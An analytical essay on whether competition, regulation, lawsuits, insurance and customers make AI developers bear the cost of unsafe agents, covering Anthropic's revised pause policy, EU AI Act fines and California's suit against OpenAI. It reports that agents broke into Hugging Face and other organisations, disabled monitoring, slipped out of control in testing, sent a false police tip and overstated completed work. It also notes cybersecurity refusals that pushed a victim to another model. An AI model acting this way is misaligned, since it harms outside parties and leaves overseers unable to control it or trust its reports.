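Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others keep developing AI at full speed.

OpenAI already had its own exception in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, which covers models capable of severe harm. OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

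| | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the exception | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Can outsiders check the trigger? | Hardly, because it depends on the company's belief | Partly, because a release is public |
| What the company still has to do | Publish its goals and grade itself | Announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's |

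OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's, which applies when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is strongest. A lead can also vanish quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI commercially but warned that the lead could be fleeting. By late October, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had regained the best model after a period of weaker models. A pause that depends on a significant lead might have applied in some months of that year and lapsed in others.

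The revision is good evidence of pressure because it damaged Anthropic's reputation for caution, one of its selling points. The blog Tech Trenches notes that investors valued the company at around $4 billion when it made the original promise. They now value it at more than a trillion dollars, so keeping the promise would cost far more. But Anthropic still froze or paused parts of its training later in 2026, so a policy's wording is an unreliable guide to what a company will do.

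On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a promise that sounds stricter than the company's policy. He said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, and that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, the promise makes no exception for a rival that is catching up. If Anthropic means it, the company could write it back into the policy. Until then, the promise counts for less than the clause it seems to contradict, because nobody has said how confident Anthropic must be that its systems are safe.

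### When a rival's conduct matters

Both companies' reasons are stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose three developers sell models that would explain how to make a weapon. If one developer fixes its model, a criminal can use either of the others, so the fix achieves little until the other two developers fix theirs. Suppose instead that each developer's agents break into 100 companies a year. If one developer stops its agents, the number of break-ins falls from 300 to 200, even if the others do nothing.

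Harmful behaviour, in the sense used here, mostly resembles the second case. When OpenAI's agents take over a wiki or Claude publishes a malicious package, it does harm however careless rivals are. Fixing such behaviour therefore still helps, though competition can make it costly. Even in Gan's model of a shared catastrophe, one company that slowed down alone achieved about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

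Kaplan's argument is stronger for long pauses in developing more capable models, because if one developer holds back, a less careful company might build the dangerous system instead.

### Employees who speak against their interest

Employees can see decisions that company filings don't disclose, but most also have a financial stake in the company. The listing lets employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, and the Associated Press expects it to make many of them millionaires. Their reassurance is therefore weaker evidence than criticism that could lower the value of their shares.

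Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment science at Anthropic, has criticised the company. The State of AI described the difficulty this created for Anthropic's prospectus. The company could describe the risk as its own staff do and concede in a legal document that it had no plan for the failure it considers most serious, or it could soften the description and have a serving head of alignment science on record contradicting it. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic chose the softer description. The episode suggests that commercial and legal considerations can affect how openly a company describes a danger, even when its researchers speak freely.

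Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, went further and resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. He was probably sincere if he gave up shares two months before a record listing. His resignation is weaker evidence about how Anthropic makes decisions, because he could believe that AI is extremely dangerous without having seen a manager overrule a safety team.

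People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of those who stay. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of staff at the leading laboratories, or of outside experts, whether commercial pressure weakens safety work. It is therefore unclear how many of Hubinger's and Coxon's colleagues agree with either of them.

### Calls to slow down together

Executives have made the argument about competition most openly. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to work on alignment. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally.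 Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies.

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg did not. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. In other words, he thought companies could hold back a particular model without an agreement.

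The calls for joint restraint may suggest that companies can't act alone. The filing gives this some support, since Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars and expects to lose ground if its models stop being competitive. The length of the proposed delay also matters, because a rival's revenue would more than quadruple in a year if it grew by 47% every quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third. Few companies would voluntarily accept that disadvantage, and one that did might then have little influence over how others develop AI.

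The less generous reading is that each company can use a call for everyone to slow down as an excuse not to slow down itself. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will accept the outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Accepting evaluators is the easier half of the proposal, because a company gives up some privacy and perhaps faces some embarrassment, whereas by slowing down it could lose customers and its position. A common slowdown would also suit whichever company is ahead, because the companies would keep their relative positions. That would explain Zuckerberg's objection, since Meta is behind, but not Musk's support, since his AI company is also behind.

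The claim that companies "cannot" pause alone is too strong for short delays. About a week after the essay appeared, OpenAI stopped frontier training for 11 days without any agreement that its rivals would stop too. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in the summer and still completed the largest share sale in history. No company has tried a year-long pause alone, so the claim that companies would need an agreement for that is plausible but untested.

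Competition explains even less about the smaller choices that shape how agents behave. Anthropic left the tasks about accepting failure out of Mythos 5's training, and it could have put them back without any rival's agreement. An industry-wide slowdown would have given the company more time to examine that decision, but to restore the tasks it would still have had to choose the model its staff liked less.

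## Whether law, liability and customers make neglect costly

People outside the company could make that kind of choice more expensive. A regulator can fine a developer, a victim can sue it, and a customer can buy from someone else. Each of these makes the developer bear more of the harm. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced inquiries in Europe and America, but nobody had yet fined either company for the summer's breaches.

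### What Europe can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. It requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce several serious risks, including AI operating outside meaningful human control (Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). The European Commission enforces these requirements through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

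OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests under the Act to 29 August. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so these requests are harder to ignore than Casar's letter to Anthropic. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. If the replies don't satisfy the Commission, it can test the model itself.

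The Commission's main difficulty is that the breaches happened during testing, and the Act exempts some research on models before they reach the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who think the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and who expect formal proceedings in December or January.

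The second reading seems stronger because, as KultureGeek notes, Article 55 of the Act covers risks that arise from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, the Act would cover the safeguarded products that customers use but not the research models that attacked Hugging Face while running without safeguards.

The Commission has shown that it will fine large foreign companies under another law, the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of global revenue. In July it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million. ChatGPT has to meet that law's stricter requirements by the end of December, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). But those requirements mainly concern illegal content and the protection of minors, so they would do little about an agent that breaks into a server.

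### Eleven days of revenue

A fine changes a company's decision only if it costs more than the company would gain by taking the risk. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. OpenAI has not confirmed this. At $70 billion,

maximum fine = 3% × $70 billion = $2.1 billion

revenue per day = $70 billion ÷ 365 = about $192 million

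fine in days of revenue = $2.1 billion ÷ $192 million = about 11 days

The 11-day figure doesn't depend on the estimate, because 3% of any company's annual revenue is about 11 days of revenue. The figure is lower for a fast-growing company, because the Act bases the fine on turnover from the previous financial year. If revenue had doubled since then, the maximum fine would equal five or six days of current revenue.

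A company that delays a model can keep selling its older ones, so it loses only part of its revenue. The table shows how long a delay would have to last to cost as much as the fine.

| Share of revenue lost during the delay | Delay that costs as much as a certain fine | Delay that costs as much as a one-in-ten chance of the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 days | 11 days |
| 20% | 55 days | 5.5 days |
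| 50% | 22 days | 2.2 days |

A company that is certain it will receive the maximum fine has a reason to accept quite a long delay. If it sees a one-in-ten chance of that fine, it has reason to accept a delay of a few days, which is enough to add a safeguard but probably not to retrain and retest a model.

This comparison leaves out the Commission's power to cut a developer off from the European market. If Europe supplied a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, 55 days of exclusion would cost as much as the maximum fine, and the losses would continue until the company satisfied the Commission. The comparison also leaves out the revenue a developer would lose after a delay ends if customers who switched to a rival's better model don't come back.

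The fine also looks larger as a share of profit. thezvi puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter at 11%, and at that margin a fine of 3% of revenue would take more than a quarter of a year's operating profit. But revenue lost through delay also comes mostly out of profit if a company has to pay for its computing whether or not it delays.

### American rules and inquiries

The American laws written specifically for advanced AI carry much smaller penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and report critical safety incidents to the state. It caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which OpenAI, with revenue of $70 billion a year, takes in every eight minutes or less. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois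 will require audits from 2028. The disclosures and audits these laws require may affect developers more than the penalties do.

There is no federal equivalent yet. Some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The White House accord also provides for audits, but it is voluntary. Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

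The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power. It opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds, citing an Axios source, that the agency also plans to seek testimony from their top executives. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violation, Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

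The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could give even a voluntary promise some legal force. A company that advertises a safeguard and then leaves it out may be deceiving its customers. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

### Models that national rules don't reach

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, thinks that attempts at control, from restricted access to pauses in research, are futile. Most apply in only one country and don't affect models people run on their own computers. He also sees nothing special about the American companies' models. A Czech company, Aisle, used a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness to reproduce Mythos's results in finding software vulnerabilities. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has openly released Kimi K3, which he considers a rival to the best American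 models. He estimates that any American lead is now only a few months.

Schneier is right that no regulator can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so rules for OpenAI and Anthropic won't stop a criminal who uses a downloaded model.

His argument is weaker for harmful behaviour that no user wants, because each developer that fixes its agents reduces the number of incidents, whatever its rivals do. If the law makes the largest sellers fix their agents, customers get the improvement without looking for it. The AI Act also covers foreign developers that sell in Europe. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* names the Chinese company DeepSeek among those the AI Office will monitor.

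Schneier's objection is stronger if the rules make regulated agents slower or less capable. Customers might then move to models that no regulator supervises, and the rules would protect fewer people each year.

### Who can sue over what an agent did

Hugging Face is the obvious company to sue OpenAI, but it worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach and is not a party to the first lawsuit over it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Other victims may not know what happened to them, or may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Engadget reported that in October one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. That probably took up some police time, which hardly anyone would sue over.

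Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, brought that first lawsuit in late September. Private parties can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, so LASST argues that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the breach. It is asking the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order safer development. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit", according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

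LASST also relies on California's anti-hacking law, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* explains. That law mostly covers people who knowingly enter a computer system without permission. OpenAI can reply that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. LASST argues that a developer can't escape responsibility by claiming that "an AI did it". The courts will have to decide whether an agent's knowledge counts as its developer's, or whether it is enough that staff had seen warning signs.

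A victim could avoid this problem by suing for negligence, which doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm. The victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. American judges sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

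Suppose monitoring a test costs $1 million and would prevent a 2% chance of $100 million in damage. The expected damage is $2 million, so a company that leaves the monitor out is careless. This calculation counts all the harm, whoever suffers it. If every victim could discover the harm, sue and recover all their losses, a developer would have as much reason to protect strangers as its customers. Few victims can do all three, and American courts are often reluctant to award strangers damages for purely financial losses.

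### What the states want

A state's attorney general can sue without having suffered a loss. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and for creating a public nuisance. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

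He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* names two defendants, both parts of OpenAI, and cites more than 80 cases in which the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be

$2,500 × 2 × 80 = $400,000

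OpenAI would earn that amount in about three minutes. But if the court instead counted a million Californians who had each read a misleading statement about safety, the penalty would be $5 billion, which is more than the maximum European fine.

Other states have made broader demands. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, mainly because they think ChatGPT harms children and other vulnerable users. Iowa and Nebraska also cited the Hugging Face attack, and Arkansas asked for a halt to tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. An order like that could cost OpenAI much more than a fine, because it would have to stop work while its rivals continued.

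California also has a reason not to press AI companies too hard, since it would lose a lot if it drove them away. It attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta still sued OpenAI, so the threat of legal action is credible.

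OpenAI announced its main repairs in August, before LASST or California had sued, so these cases can't have caused them, though the expectation of lawsuits may have contributed. The clearest effect of official pressure so far is that investigators have learned more. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 incidents of lost control but had published only 27 by the time he sued. In September OpenAI had promised to err on the side of transparency. It may still have been reviewing the remaining cases, but on these figures the investigation revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had.

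Lawsuits may also make companies less candid. Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own reports, including its account of agents that disabled monitoring and its research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's finding that its production safeguards could cut infrastructure attacks more than a hundredfold is useful to other developers, but it would also help a lawyer argue that the company had a remedy and didn't use it. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a company couldn't protect itself by staying silent.

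### Contracts and insurance

Customers are often in a worse legal position than strangers harmed by the same agent, because they have signed a contract. Software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability to what the customer has paid over the past year, a limit that strangers have not agreed to. If a business pays $5,000 a year for an agent that deletes records worth $200,000, such a limit would let it recover at most 2.5% of its loss.

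A business that uses an agent may also have to pay for harm the agent does to its customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800, but under the same principle, a bank or hospital could have to pay for an agent's much larger mistake. It could then try to recover the money from the developer, if their contract allowed it.

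Insurance could give developers another reason to be careful, since insurers can charge more for risky practices or refuse to cover them. But some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident.

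A developer without insurance pays for its own accidents, so it has a stronger motive to prevent them. But no insurer inspects its sandboxes before agreeing to cover the developer. Even full liability would not give a developer enough motive to prevent the worst accidents. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost two times its total assets or a hundred times.

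### What customers have punished

Customers who can't recover much in court can still take their business elsewhere. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when it also disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's, and doesn't mention the breaches as a cause. He says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with data retention in Anthropic's Fable model and claims that usage dips in the summer. He expected growth to pick up again after the release of Opus 5.5.

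This is one commentator's judgement, and buyers can't always tell misbehaviour from poor performance. A customer whose agent reports finishing 80 files after opening 11 may simply conclude that the model is bad. Some of the dislike for those Opus models may have been a reaction to their overstating what they had done. There is less evidence that customers left because Claude had attacked somebody else.

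OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered a mass departure of customers either. Axios reported its $70 billion revenue rate about two months after the Hugging Face breach became public. But total revenue can rise even when customers restrict how they use OpenAI's agents. A bank might keep them away from its payment systems while its programmers use more of them than before. Cancelled contracts, or buyers' stated reasons for changing supplier, would be better evidence.

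Hugging Face, the victim of the year's best-known agent attack, did turn to a different supplier during the attack, but because other companies' models were too restricted. According to Schneier, it couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse the break-in, because both companies limit what their models will do in cybersecurity. Those limits exist to prevent misuse, but they led Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead.
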